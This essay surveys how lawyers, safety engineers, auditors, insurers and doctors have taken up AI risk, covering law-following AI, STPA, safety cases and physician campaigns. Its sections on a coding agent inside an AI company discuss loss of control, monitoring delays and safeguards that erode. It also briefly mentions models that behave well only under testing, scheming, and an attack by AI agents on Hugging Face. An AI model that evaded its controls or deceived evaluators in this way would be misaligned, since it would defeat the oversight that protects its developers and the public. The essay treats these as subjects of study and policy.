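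The annual report for 2022, published in May 2023, gives the likely reasons. Legal academics and policymakers had become less receptive to openly longtermist work since the collapse of FTX, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made them more willing to take AI seriously. The project also expected transformative AI sooner than before, probably from an American company, and thought it had already achieved much of what it could with general arguments about future generations.

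LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* gives a shorter version of the story. Winter and Martínez met at Harvard Law School in 2019, launched the project with two colleagues, explored several problems and became convinced that AI mattered most. The account doesn't mention effective altruism or longtermism. Its reason for concentrating on AI is believable, but it does not explain why LawAI also dropped that moral vocabulary.

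The organisation seems to have dropped that vocabulary so that a judge or professor could work on questions such as who should pay when an AI agent causes harm, without first deciding how much weight to give people born in a thousand years. The change also protected the organisation from the reputation of effective altruism, which had become a liability in Washington. But it made the organisation less open, because a student who reads only the current website would not learn where it came from.

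Application numbers do not show that the new name brought in more people. The summer fellowship received 864 applications in 2023 and 638 in 2024, the first summer under the new name. In 2025 it received 4,971, nearly eight times as many as the year before. LawAI reports a 9.5-fold rise in fellowship applications that year, but its total of 6,089 includes a new winter programme. The summer increase came while lawmakers in Europe and America were arguing about AI rules and many lawyers wanted to understand them.

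LawAI still looks for a certain outlook on AI. Its summer 2027 fellowship requires no experience of AI research, but LawAI asks candidates early on for their perspective on AI development and its implications for society. It chooses academic fellows partly by whether their research interests could address changes at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution. A lawyer no longer has to think like a longtermist to join, but one who expects AI to be an ordinary technology might struggle to be selected. LawAI has also kept its old recruiting channels. An effective altruism opportunities board listed LawAI's *Summer Research Fellowship (Legal Frontiers)* for 2026 under global catastrophic risks.

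### AI agents that obey the law

LawAI's most distinctive research proposal is law-following AI. Cullen O'Keefe, its director of research, and three co-authors published the main article on the idea in the Fordham Law Review in 2025. They proposed designing AI agents to obey a set of human laws and refuse orders to break them. Courts could still hold an agent's owners or users responsible for what it did.

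One of the co-authors, Janna Tay, is an example of how the earlier recruitment could succeed. She practised as a private lawyer, took part in the Legal Priorities Project's programmes, set up a working group on law and AI, and is now a research manager at LawAI.

Winter defended the idea before a committee of the European Parliament in July 2025. He argued that laws express a society's collective will, whereas a company chooses its models' values by itself. If a parliament changed a law, agents built this way could adapt their behaviour. They would also make it harder for someone in power to find a machine that would obey any order.

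In January 2026, Kolt and colleagues placed this proposal within a wider field, legal alignment. They define it as research on designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. It differs from regulation, which controls the people and companies that make and use AI. A legally aligned agent would not make fraudulent claims in an advertisement, even if the law on fraud did not strictly apply to software. Similarly, one of the risks that California's law on frontier AI covers is a model doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

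The law could also help where no rule gives a clear answer. Judges often apply old rules to new facts by comparing earlier cases or following accepted principles for reading a text. Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems could use similar methods to interpret developers' broad instructions.

Some legal relationships might serve as models for designing AI agents. Agency law governs people, such as employees, who act on behalf of others. It limits what they may do without permission, sometimes obliges them to ask for clarification, and sets rules for delegating work. An AI agent that hands tasks to other agents raises much the same problems, so its designers could start from rules that courts have refined over a long time.

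The proposal has some serious gaps. Many crimes require intent, and it is unclear what intent would mean for a machine. An agent that obeyed every law of a dictatorship would serve the dictator. Kolt and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by looking to legitimate institutions in democratic societies, but then someone must decide which institutions qualify. They also call legal alignment a "lower bound", because plenty of harmful conduct is legal.

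The hardest problem for legal alignment is that a system could know the law perfectly and have no reason to obey it. Bowman described the same problem for human values. Legal alignment deals more with what a system should aim at than with how to make it pursue those aims, and for the second task it relies on the same imperfect training methods as the rest of the field.

Henry Thompson, an economist who was a LawAI summer fellow in 2025, used a simple model to show that limited budgets and government sanctions could lead an agent with alien goals to behave normally. People with bad motives often obey the law for similar reasons. The argument holds only while the agent needs money and cannot escape punishment, and those conditions are least certain for the very capable systems that most worry AI safety researchers.

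### Professors and practitioners

By 2026 legal research on AI risk had spread well beyond one organisation. In *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety*, Arbel, Copus and colleagues (2024) argued for "AI safety law" as a field of scholarship and invited other academics to join it. Yonathan Arbel is a law professor at the University of Alabama and a co-director of the Center for Law & AI Risk, according to AI Frontiers' *Yonathan Arbel*. He leads a programme focused on AI safety at the university, according to its School of Law's *AI Legal Studies*. The programme's definition of safety includes deploying AI in an "equitable manner", which covers some of the concerns of the AI ethics community.

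These scholars have needed to win respect from their own profession. Manifund's *Funding a consortium of legal scholars and academics doing AI safety* describes a grant to cover flights and hotels for a symposium that Arbel and two other law professors were organising at a leading law review. The grantmaker hoped that publication there would give AI safety credibility and prestige in law schools. Unlike many of the field's computer scientists, the legal scholars chose to work through academic journals.

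The community is small, and many of its members are connected. *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* has eight authors, six of whom appear in LawAI's 2025 annual report as visiting fellows or research affiliates. Of the four people who led the legal alignment paper or made core contributions to it, O'Keefe works for LawAI and two others are affiliates. Most of these scholars have university posts, so the overlap does not make them dependent on LawAI. The legal alignment paper's 17 authors also include Noah Feldman and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote *AI Safety for Everyone*.

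LawAI had 28 staff by the end of 2025 and spent $5.1 million that year, more than four times as much as in 2022. Its director gave legal advice to the European AI Office on the safety chapter of a code of practice for general-purpose AI, and some of its former researchers have taken jobs there. In its finance report, LawAI thanks foundations and individual donors but does not name them.

In 2026 LawAI advertised a fellowship to help legal scholars become professors at American law schools. Aspiring professors often spend a year or two in a temporary university post, writing articles that may persuade a school to hire them. LawAI's alternative lasts two years, pays $130,000 a year and requires no teaching. Fellows work with an academic mentor and practise for job interviews.

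Law schools might worry that donors are paying for friendly scholarship. LawAI promises that its outside funders will have no say over who becomes a fellow or what fellows write. Fellows may choose their own questions, publish without approval and criticise LawAI. These are substantial protections, but LawAI selects fellows partly for their research interests, so it can still influence which subjects future professors study. Applications closed in July 2026 and some fellows may not start until September 2027, so it is too early to know whether law schools will hire them.

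Legal scholars now have their own research community on AI risk. Its members hold ordinary academic posts, publish in law journals and study questions that other legal scholars recognise. The community still relies heavily on philanthropy and on one organisation with roots in effective altruism, and it would be more secure if law schools paid for more of the work.

The community has much less reach among lawyers who represent clients. In July 2026 a barrister with over ten years' experience in litigation and human rights appealed to colleagues in *What lawyers can do for AI safety*. The barrister thought political will was scarcer than research, and that lawyers could help because they have access to legislators, judges and the media. The barrister proposed campaigns for new human rights related to AI, which middle-sized countries could lead, and also listed privacy, copyright, labour and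 autonomous weapons so that lawyers could start with a subject they already knew.

Some of the barrister's other ideas came from the courtroom. Safety tests of AI models have no agreed standard of proof, and the barrister was considering whether lawyers could help set one, since they are used to testing evidence that an opponent has reason to attack. The barrister was also considering whether cross-examination could be used to test the models.

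## From 2022: safety engineers, auditors and insurers

Safety engineers have long argued with regulators over the barrister's question of how much proof of safety is enough. They work in nuclear power, aviation, chemical plants and other industries where one accident can kill many people. In 2022 Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands published a handbook chapter on applying their methods to AI. AI companies have since borrowed some of those methods, and insurers and auditors have begun to see a market.

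### What the older industries know

Safety engineers list hazards (possible sources of harm) before an accident happens. They estimate the risk of each hazard from the probability and severity of harm, then remove the hazards they can and reduce the risk from the rest. For example, a nuclear plant may need a harmful chemical, so its managers give protective equipment to the workers who handle it. Staff record the remaining hazards in a log, and a named person decides whether to accept them. British regulators expect companies to keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next step would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Engineers call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

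Companies often set out this work in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The argument starts with a broad claim, such as that a reactor will not release dangerous amounts of radiation. Engineers divide it into smaller claims until each one rests on a test, a calculation or other evidence, so a regulator who doubts the conclusion can look for the weak step. Engineers keep revising the case until the system goes out of service.

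Many of these habits came from accidents. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) attributes the safety of today's reactors to decades of trial and error, shared information, accredited training and close oversight. People in the industry say that "an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere", because a disaster in one country can stop construction in others. Nuclear operators and airlines therefore report and investigate incidents so that their competitors can learn from them.

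Insurers put a price on risk. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 similar machines, and each year about 100 of them cause a loss of $50,000 each. It can expect to pay out $5 million a year, or $500 per machine. If it charges careless owners more than careful ones, it also gives the careless owners a reason to improve.

### Leveson's system safety

From the 1940s, engineers studied accidents mainly as chains of events that began when a part broke or a person made a mistake. This approach worked less well for machines that ran on software, because software can do exactly what its programmers specified and still contribute to a disaster. In the early 2000s the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), in which safety depends on how people, machines and organisations control one another. Under this model, checking each part separately is not enough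 to show that a system is safe.

Leveson calls the wider discipline system safety and defines it as "the management of hazards". Her definition covers managers' attitudes, politics, the law and the licensing of critical staff as well as engineering. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) quotes it at length.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows why a part's good record in one aircraft is not enough to prove it safe in another. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. But the subsystem worked differently in the new aircraft, and nobody told the pilots about key differences. Fatal crashes followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for more than a year.

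Leveson and John Thomas turned the model into a method for finding hazards, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) illustrates the method's first step with a roof repair. The loss the builders want to avoid is a worker's death, and the hazard is a fall from the bare edge. They can fence this roof but not the neighbour's, so the neighbour's roof is outside the system they are analysing.

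Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. Commands run down the diagram and information about their effects runs back up. Each controller, whether a person, a program or an organisation, acts on assumptions about the state of what it controls, and those assumptions may be wrong.

The analysts then ask how each command could cause harm. It might be missing, wrong, badly timed or out of order, or it might last too long or stop too soon. Next, they look for the causes of these problems and change the design. In an example given in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), pilots cannot reliably judge their distance from other aircraft, so designers add an automatic warning. The analysts then repeat the process, because the warning system may create new hazards.

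*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that the method can find dangers even when every component works properly. The method treats the violation of anything people value as a loss, so analysts can use it to study unfair treatment as well as injury. Rismani and colleagues tried it on three kinds of AI: a system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump and programs that generate pictures. The main steps worked for all three, but the analysts had to adapt them because some AI systems act with little supervision, produce very varied outputs or work in ways that nobody can fully explain.

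### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to an AI agent that writes code for the company that developed it. They modelled a typical company from public documents and assumed that it already monitored its agents and had people review their code. One loss they considered was that staff could no longer control the company's code and computers.

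Their diagram includes a safety team, a software engineer, the agent and the code. Suppose the agent has already done harm by the time the safety team orders it to stop. The team may have known what to do but had to wait for the company's approval, or the warning may have sat in a queue before anyone saw it. A test of the model could measure how often the agent misbehaves, but not how long the company takes to respond.

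Carlucci and colleagues used another engineering technique to study how safeguards weaken during ordinary work. Staff may grant more exceptions over time, while reviewers may have more code to check in the same hours. Each decision can seem sensible, but pressure to work faster pushes them all toward weaker safeguards. When the company adopts a stronger model, safeguards designed for the old one may suddenly be inadequate, even though nobody has made an obvious mistake.

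They also found that the documents companies had published gave someone the authority to expand the use of a model before an audit, but named nobody with matching authority to restrict it. The companies may well have such a person internally.

Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of these hazards occurs at a real company, and they accept that other analysts could draw a different diagram from the same documents. But they show that the method can produce specific questions for a company to answer. Their project came out of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, so safety engineering has at least reached the field's own training system.

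### Dobbe's critique

The first full International AI Safety Report, published by 96 experts in January 2025, described audits, overlapping layers of defence and safety cases as practices that AI developers could adopt from other industries. It also warned that regulators need enough technical expertise to judge safety cases, and that these cases may leave out important risks.

Dobbe replied the following week that AI safety was "stuck in technical terms". The experts had recognised the value of system safety but left it out of their summary and recommendations and concentrated on technical remedies. Their glossary defined a system as AI models plus components such as filters and user interfaces. The definition omitted the people who use the system and the rules they work under, where Leveson would look for many of the hazards.

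Dobbe's main complaint is that AI researchers confuse safety with reliability. A facial recognition system can identify people very accurately and help a government persecute them. Weather models are sometimes wrong, but aircraft still fly safely because pilots have current measurements and train for sudden changes. Making a model more reliable may therefore do little for safety, and an unreliable model may be safe enough in a well-designed system.

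Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, since nobody can judge whether software is safe without knowing how people will use it. Software also has few physical limits, so developers keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands the whole. For dangerous settings, Dobbe often prefers simpler systems that engineers can analyse.

The distinction between safety and reliability is sound and useful, but the weather example depends on pilots having another source of information and time to act on it. A company that relies on a very capable agent may have neither. Some AI safety researchers also worry about a model that behaves well only during testing, and better management alone would not reveal such a model's aims. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their technique for studying everyday work, which assumes that people and machines are doing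 their best and does not cover an agent that deliberately works against its controls.

Some people go further than Dobbe and treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to this view. They accept that it fits much technical work, such as detecting unusual inputs, but say the field also includes philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power, and proposals to license developers according to the computing power they use. If funders and officials recognised only engineering methods, they could neglect this other work even where it prevented more harm than engineering did. They also argue that traditional safety engineering has never dealt with anything like an autonomous AI agent.

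Their argument is strongest for the philosophical work. It is weaker for policy, because Leveson's definition already includes politics and licensing. It does not count against borrowing particular methods, since they set out to rebut only the claim that engineering defines the field.

Safety specialists have gained some influence since then. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists Rismani as an author. IISD's summary of the report, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, notes that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn risk management practices into legal requirements.

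### Borrowing the safety case

The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety policies. As of January 2025, frontier developers had not yet published any safety cases, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). That November, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described their use as limited and their suitability for general-purpose AI as contested. By April 2026, outsiders had reviewed at least one, as discussed in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

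Feakins and two colleagues at the University of York, who work on safety assurance, think AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method. In the AI version, a developer typically finishes a model, tests it for dangerous abilities and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found none. Aircraft makers also test their products, but they rely on careful decisions throughout the design and would not accept test flights without a crash as enough evidence of safety.

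The York researchers show what a fuller case might include, using the example of a model that could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The developer would first ask what dangerous knowledge the model could learn from its training data. Since no developer can remove all of it from such a large collection, the next step is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. That training is imperfect, so the developer adds another safeguard, records the remaining risk and names the person who accepts it. The case would also cover monitoring after release.

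Feakins and colleagues also found some clear misunderstandings. AI researchers had suggested that critics write a "risk case", an argument that a system is dangerous, for regulators to read alongside the safety case. The first international report repeated the idea. But the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, and Britain's defence ministry had considered and rejected them. This history is a reason for caution, but it does not prove that the idea would fail for AI. A developer has a strong incentive to make its own product look safe, so a regulator could still learn from a well-informed critic.

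Verma and Williams, who work in nuclear safety, found only a few attempts to write safety cases for AI in industries such as theirs. The examples they cite concern hypothetical systems and would be hard to extend to others. They doubt that the traditional approach can give the certainty a nuclear plant needs. They are writing about AI used inside the nuclear industry, and an ordinary office chatbot could meet a lower standard, but a model that might cause a catastrophe should arguably face one at least as strict.

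### Where the methods carry over

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Most of the lessons concern arms races and treaties, but a newer group of works deals with domestic safety regulation. These works recommend that developers prove their systems safe before using them, that an expert regulator oversee each system throughout its life, and that companies decide in advance which incidents they must report.

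Hatz also describes important differences. Software is harder to track than uranium, AI changes faster than reactors do, and private companies control most of its development. Governments also disagree about the danger far more than they did after the bombing of Hiroshima. Hatz still considers the comparison useful, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is informative. That is reasonable, but the review included only works that made recommendations for AI, so it probably left out many people who saw nothing worth borrowing.

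The lack of failure data is a more basic obstacle. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail because thousands of similar valves have been in use for years, and analysts can make similar estimates for cyberattacks from decades of records. Carlucci and colleagues note that there are no past cases of a catastrophic loss of control over AI. They also found no accepted way to break such an event into steps whose probabilities could be estimated. Engineers can study smaller incidents, such as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which makes incident reporting one of the most useful practices to copy. But they cannot tell from these incidents how often a much worse event would occur.

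The usual way of calculating risk also fails for extinction. If risk is probability multiplied by severity, and a company treats the end of humanity as infinitely bad, then even a tiny probability gives an infinite risk. Feakins and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem with ALARP, which involves judging whether further precautions are worth their cost. ALARP is less useful for the earlier decision of whether to build the system at all.

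AI also lacks the fixed design that many engineering methods assume. Regulators can examine a reactor's design before construction, and operators then run the reactor for decades. AI developers only partly understand how their models work, replace them often and sell them for uses they cannot list in advance. This particularly limits formal methods, in which engineers prove mathematically that software meets its specification. STPA is less affected because it needs only a description of who controls what, although analysts must update that description whenever the company changes its model or procedures.

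The lessons about organisations may carry over best, since they depend on neither failure rates nor a fixed design. In July 2026, Kroll and colleagues drew six such lessons from past disasters and described how AI companies could repeat the mistakes:

| Lesson from past disasters | Earlier case | Possible form in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Challenger space shuttle | Managers treat a good test score as proof of safety |
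| Growth and profit outweigh caution | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers have no power to stop a release |
| Constant haste uses up safety margins | Chernobyl | Companies rush out models to keep up with rivals |
| Staff suppress bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Lawyers and publicists control research on harms |
| Safe parts can form an unsafe system | Chernobyl | Developers rely on filters and neglect the wider system |
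| Designers pass responsibility to users | Uber's self-driving car | A human reviewer takes the blame for the machine |

At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department found in a test that rising interest rates could ruin the bank, and staff responded by changing the test's assumptions. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car failed to recognise a cyclist and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, though people are poor at staying alert while a machine drives.

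Kroll and colleagues recommend giving critics inside a company access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions. Appointing an official dissenter achieves little if everyone treats the objections as a formality. Before the Challenger launch, engineers warned about the cold, but managers under pressure went ahead.

This evidence is limited because Kroll and colleagues start from organisations that suffered disasters. Many others probably worked in haste or discouraged bad news but avoided disaster by luck, so the cases cannot show how much each habit raises the risk. The habits are still worth correcting because the remedies are fairly cheap and do not depend on any forecast about AI.

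Kroll and colleagues also reject the AI safety field's concern with existential risk, which they think distracts from harm in real systems. They go further than their evidence allows. Safety engineers try to identify disasters before the first one happens, and Carlucci and colleagues used safety engineering to study loss of control. Its methods can serve both sides of the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics.

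### What insurers will cover

Insurers have begun by covering ordinary business losses. Since 2018 the German company Munich Re has insured against AI products performing worse than their makers promised. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that covers legal claims against businesses whose AI tools perform badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that came to public attention the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. One of its founders came from the AI safety field, having been chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models.

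Other insurers have tried to limit their exposure. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses, for use from January 2026, that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A business's existing insurance may therefore not cover a chatbot's mistakes.

The caution makes sense because insurance works best when many customers face similar risks but few suffer losses at the same time. Thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, so one fault could produce thousands of claims in the same week. An insurer would also have no past claims to help it price cover for a catastrophe, and it might not have enough money to pay out. Selling cover against chatbot errors gives an insurer little experience of either problem.

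Hatz describes one model, the liability regimes for nuclear power, which make a plant's operator responsible for an accident, cap what it must pay, and require it to carry insurance or have a government guarantee. A similar system for AI would give insurers a reason to inspect developers and charge them more for dangerous practices. But it would leave the public to bear losses above the cap, and no insurance payment could make up for a catastrophe that destroyed the insurer and its customers.

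### Illinois and the work of auditors

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

The Illinois law creates demand that recruitment appeals did not, because a developer must find an auditor every year, whatever either of them thinks about human extinction. Social scientists and security specialists who answered the appeals had to take an interest in AI risk and then hope for a job. An experienced auditor from aviation or finance could do part of the work without leaving the profession, and an audit firm has a reason to train younger staff because the work recurs every year.

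Auditors will need to look beyond a company's written policies. Carlucci and colleagues suggest measuring how much of an agent's activity the company monitors, how quickly staff respond to warnings, and whether reviewers can keep up with the code that agents produce. They also suggest recording the number and age of exceptions to security rules. Publishing all of this could help attackers, so they propose publishing summaries and showing the full data to an auditor in confidence.

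Few people have all the necessary skills. Some works in Hatz's review propose dividing the job, with private firms auditing management and security under public supervision, and public bodies testing the models for the most dangerous abilities. This would let ordinary auditors use what they already know, but it would also increase the government's need for technical staff, which it already struggles to hire.

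Auditors will find it difficult to stay independent in such a small market. If an audit firm has only a handful of possible clients, losing one could seriously damage it, so it may hesitate to judge a client harshly.

Kroll and colleagues doubt that audits focused on models make anyone safer, and consider many of them rituals that nobody has shown to reduce risk. The November 2025 update to the international report provides some support for this worry, citing a study of 20 organisations in which few systematically checked whether their documented safety controls matched what happened in practice. An audit could provide that check if the auditor examines incidents and daily work as well as documents.

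The auditors will also need standards to audit against. Car makers have an international standard that sets safety levels for their electronics, and engineers derive detailed requirements from it. Feakins and colleagues found no comparable set of standards for frontier AI. Without one, an auditor can check whether a developer kept its own promises, but will find it much harder to judge whether those promises were strict enough.

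## From 2023: doctors and public health workers

In May 2023, a group of doctors and public health specialists warned in a medical journal that AI could threaten human existence, and compared the danger with that of nuclear weapons in the 1980s. Health workers have since made several proposals for dealing with AI risk, mostly without help from the AI safety field.

### Watching for harm

Public health agencies try to notice a problem before they understand it. They define what counts as a case, ask clinics and laboratories to report every one, and investigate if the total rises above what they would expect. The same method could work for some harms from AI. Armitage (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health*, imagines a chatbot agreeing with a patient who plans to stop taking antipsychotic medicine abruptly. A doctor who hears of one such conversation may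 think it was a one-off, but if many clinics recorded them in the same way, an agency could see whether they were becoming more common.

Health officials are also used to acting on incomplete evidence. In an outbreak, they may have to decide whether to close schools before anyone knows how the disease spreads. They must then explain the decision to the public without causing panic or giving false comfort, a skill they call risk communication.

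Armitage, a family doctor who also teaches at the University of Nottingham, says health workers could offer these skills, along with international networks and a high level of public trust. But patients who believe a doctor about vaccines may not believe the same doctor about neural networks. The Association of Schools and Programs of Public Health (ASPPH), an American body, admits in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Health* that trust in institutions is strained.

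### The *BMJ Global Health* article

Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) gave the May 2023 warning in *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence*, an article in BMJ Global Health. Frederik Federspiel worked at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, and David McCoy at a United Nations University institute in Kuala Lumpur. Ruth Mitchell was board chair and Carlos Umaña co-president of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a federation of doctors' groups. The other author, Asha Asokan, was an independent consultant on human rights and peace.

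Federspiel and colleagues described three threats from the misuse of narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks). The first was control and manipulation. Governments and other powerful groups can use AI to sort huge collections of personal data, then watch people or influence how they vote. According to BMJ Group's press release *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*, the article cited elections in Kenya, the United States and France, as well as China's Social Credit System, and said at least 75 other countries were expanding AI surveillance. They feared that such uses, together with faked images and video, would destroy trust and cause conflicts that damage health.

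The second threat was weapons that find and kill people without human supervision. Manufacturers could produce them cheaply and attach them to small drones. The third was unemployment. Forecasts of job losses from AI over the following decade ranged from tens to hundreds of millions. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted the article's list of problems associated with unemployment, including alcohol and drug use, depression and a higher risk of suicide.

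The article also gave examples of harm within medicine, including an "AI-driven" pulse oximeter, a device that estimates blood oxygen. It overestimated oxygen levels in people with darker skin, so some of them received too little treatment. This is a weak example of harm from AI, because ordinary oximeters, which shine light through the skin, have the same fault.

Federspiel and colleagues then turned to AGI that could improve itself. They thought it might harm or subjugate people, deliberately or not, and that the danger would grow once it was connected to vehicles, weapons and the other digital systems that societies depend on. The first three threats are close to the concerns of the AI ethics community, and the fourth is the central worry of AI safety. Federspiel and colleagues could cover all four in one article because they judged each by its effect on health. They presented no new data,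 and BMJ Group labelled the article analysis and opinion, though outside reviewers had checked it.

The article called on governments to prohibit certain types and uses of AI, and to stop the development of self-improving AGI until they had effective regulation. It also called for these decisions to be protected from lobbying by companies with a stake in the outcome. BMJ Group's headline about a "halt to AI R&D" went much further, since halting all AI research would also have stopped work on the medical tools that the article described as promising.

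No AI safety group appears to have been directly involved in the article. None of the five authors listed an affiliation with one, and they declared no funding. The field influenced the article indirectly, since Federspiel and colleagues wrote that they "echo calls for a moratorium". In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had held the Puerto Rico conference in 2015, had called for a pause on the most advanced AI in an open letter. The article's reference number contains the year 2022, which suggests that the authors submitted a first version before the letter came out.

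The press covered the article at once. The Guardian reported on it, and The Irish Times reprinted the story as *AI poses risk to health of millions and could cause social division* (2023). Advisory Board (2023), a research firm for health care organisations, summarised the article. Axios highlighted an awkward passage in which the authors urged health workers to warn the public, although some of their own colleagues were promoting AI in medicine.

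Five months later, *UK AI Safety Summit will Impact Global Health* (2023) argued that experts in health and human rights urgently needed to join the talks around Britain's AI safety summit. It also criticized the use of health as a rhetorical excuse for rushing out technology that benefits elites. The medical profession as a whole showed less interest. In May 2025 Armitage wrote that health professionals had paid "almost no regard" to the threats from AGI. He gave no count of articles or campaigns, and he had a reason to stress neglect because he was calling for action. Still, two years of publicity had evidently not produced a movement he could join.

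### How doctors campaigned against nuclear weapons

Doctors had studied the effects of nuclear weapons from the start. In *Why and How Should Physicians Mitigate Threats of Nuclear War?*, Lee, Kellis and colleagues (2025) recount that physicians on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, warned before the first test that the weather would carry radioactive material to American civilians. Researchers in St Louis later collected children's baby teeth and found excessive amounts of strontium-90, a radioactive substance that bomb tests release. Lee and colleagues think these findings and lobbying by the American group Physicians for Social Responsibility helped persuade President Kennedy to sign the 1963 treaty that ended above-ground tests by its signatories.

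The numbers of American and Soviet warheads kept rising. Two cardiologists, Bernard Lown of the United States and Yevgeny Chazov of the Soviet Union, had met in the 1960s, and in 1980 they and several others founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW). By the time it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, it had 145,000 doctors in 41 countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Nuclear Doctors’ Group Gets Peace Prize* (1985).

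IPPNW's members told the public and political leaders what a nuclear war would do to human bodies and to the hospitals meant to treat them. The Norwegian Nobel Committee praised them for spreading "authoritative information", which it thought increased public opposition to the weapons. The members also kept to one subject. Lown said in his acceptance speech, quoted in IPPNW's *Nobel Peace Prizes*, that they were not indifferent to other human rights but put survival first. Their immediate demand was a freeze on nuclear tests.

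IPPNW worked with both superpowers, and Chazov's post as a Soviet deputy health minister gave it access to his government but also made it easier to suspect the group of serving Moscow. The Soviet authorities had refused to let the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov collect the 1975 peace prize. Ten years later they hailed the award to IPPNW, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nobel peace Prize Won by Anti-War Physicians* reported.

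Lee and colleagues credit the doctors with a role in the 1987 treaty by which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. The size of that role is uncertain, because Lee and colleagues are campaigners themselves and both governments had other reasons to sign. Doctors' part in the later treaty banning nuclear weapons is better documented. IPPNW launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons in 2007. *Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War*, a joint editorial in medical journals, describes how IPPNW, the World Medical Association, the International Council of Nurses and other bodies presented evidence at the treaty negotiations. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the treaty, but no country with nuclear weapons supports it.

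### Where the comparison holds and fails

Medicine can do little after a nuclear war or an AI takeover, so doctors can only help beforehand. Lown and Chazov showed that people in a respected profession can talk to their foreign counterparts even when their governments distrust each other. American and Chinese doctors could try having similar talks about AI.

The main difference is the evidence. Doctors had examined survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where about 210,000 people died soon after the bombings, and had found leukaemia and heart disease among them. They had also recorded thyroid cancer near test sites in the Marshall Islands and Kazakhstan. Nobody has a comparable record of injuries from a loss of control over AI. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face was a computer intrusion and caused no injuries for doctors to examine.

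Doctors' warnings about nuclear war also went beyond the injuries they had seen. Lee and colleagues cite models in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, threatening two billion people with famine after a war between India and Pakistan and five billion after one between the United States and Russia. These are forecasts too, but they built on what scientists already knew about bombs, smoke and crops. Forecasts about AGI depend on how a future system will behave, which researchers understand much less well.

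Lee and colleagues advise doctors to begin with the proven health effects of nuclear weapons, because people can dispute whether a war would cause extinction. Doctors worried about AI could follow this advice, but the harms they can prove today are mostly biased tools and bad medical advice. Those harms justify better testing of medical AI, but doctors would still need arguments from AI researchers to justify a moratorium on AGI.

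A moratorium on self-improving AGI would also be harder to define than a freeze on nuclear tests. Other countries can often detect a nuclear explosion with seismometers. Self-improvement has no such clear beginning, and Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic adopts. Another difference is that many doctors want AI to read scans and write letters, whereas they had no use for nuclear bombs in their work.

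Lee and colleagues write that most physicians do not see preventing nuclear war as part of their job. Campaigning against nuclear weapons takes time from patients and research, employers rarely pay for it, and political disagreements can damage a career. Doctors will probably be even harder to recruit for a campaign about AGI, because there is less medical evidence of its dangers.

### A treaty, a coalition and a new specialty

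In January 2024, *Global health in the age of AI* (Faerron Guzmán, 2024), published in PLOS Global Public Health, proposed a worldwide AI treaty that would ban the most harmful uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons, regulate others, such as mass surveillance, and hold companies and governments to account. Carlos Faerron Guzmán, of the University of Maryland, Baltimore, worried both that AI could escape human control and that poor countries would receive its benefits last. He recalled that early in the HIV epidemic, countries without access to medicines suffered terribly because the world had no fair way to share them.

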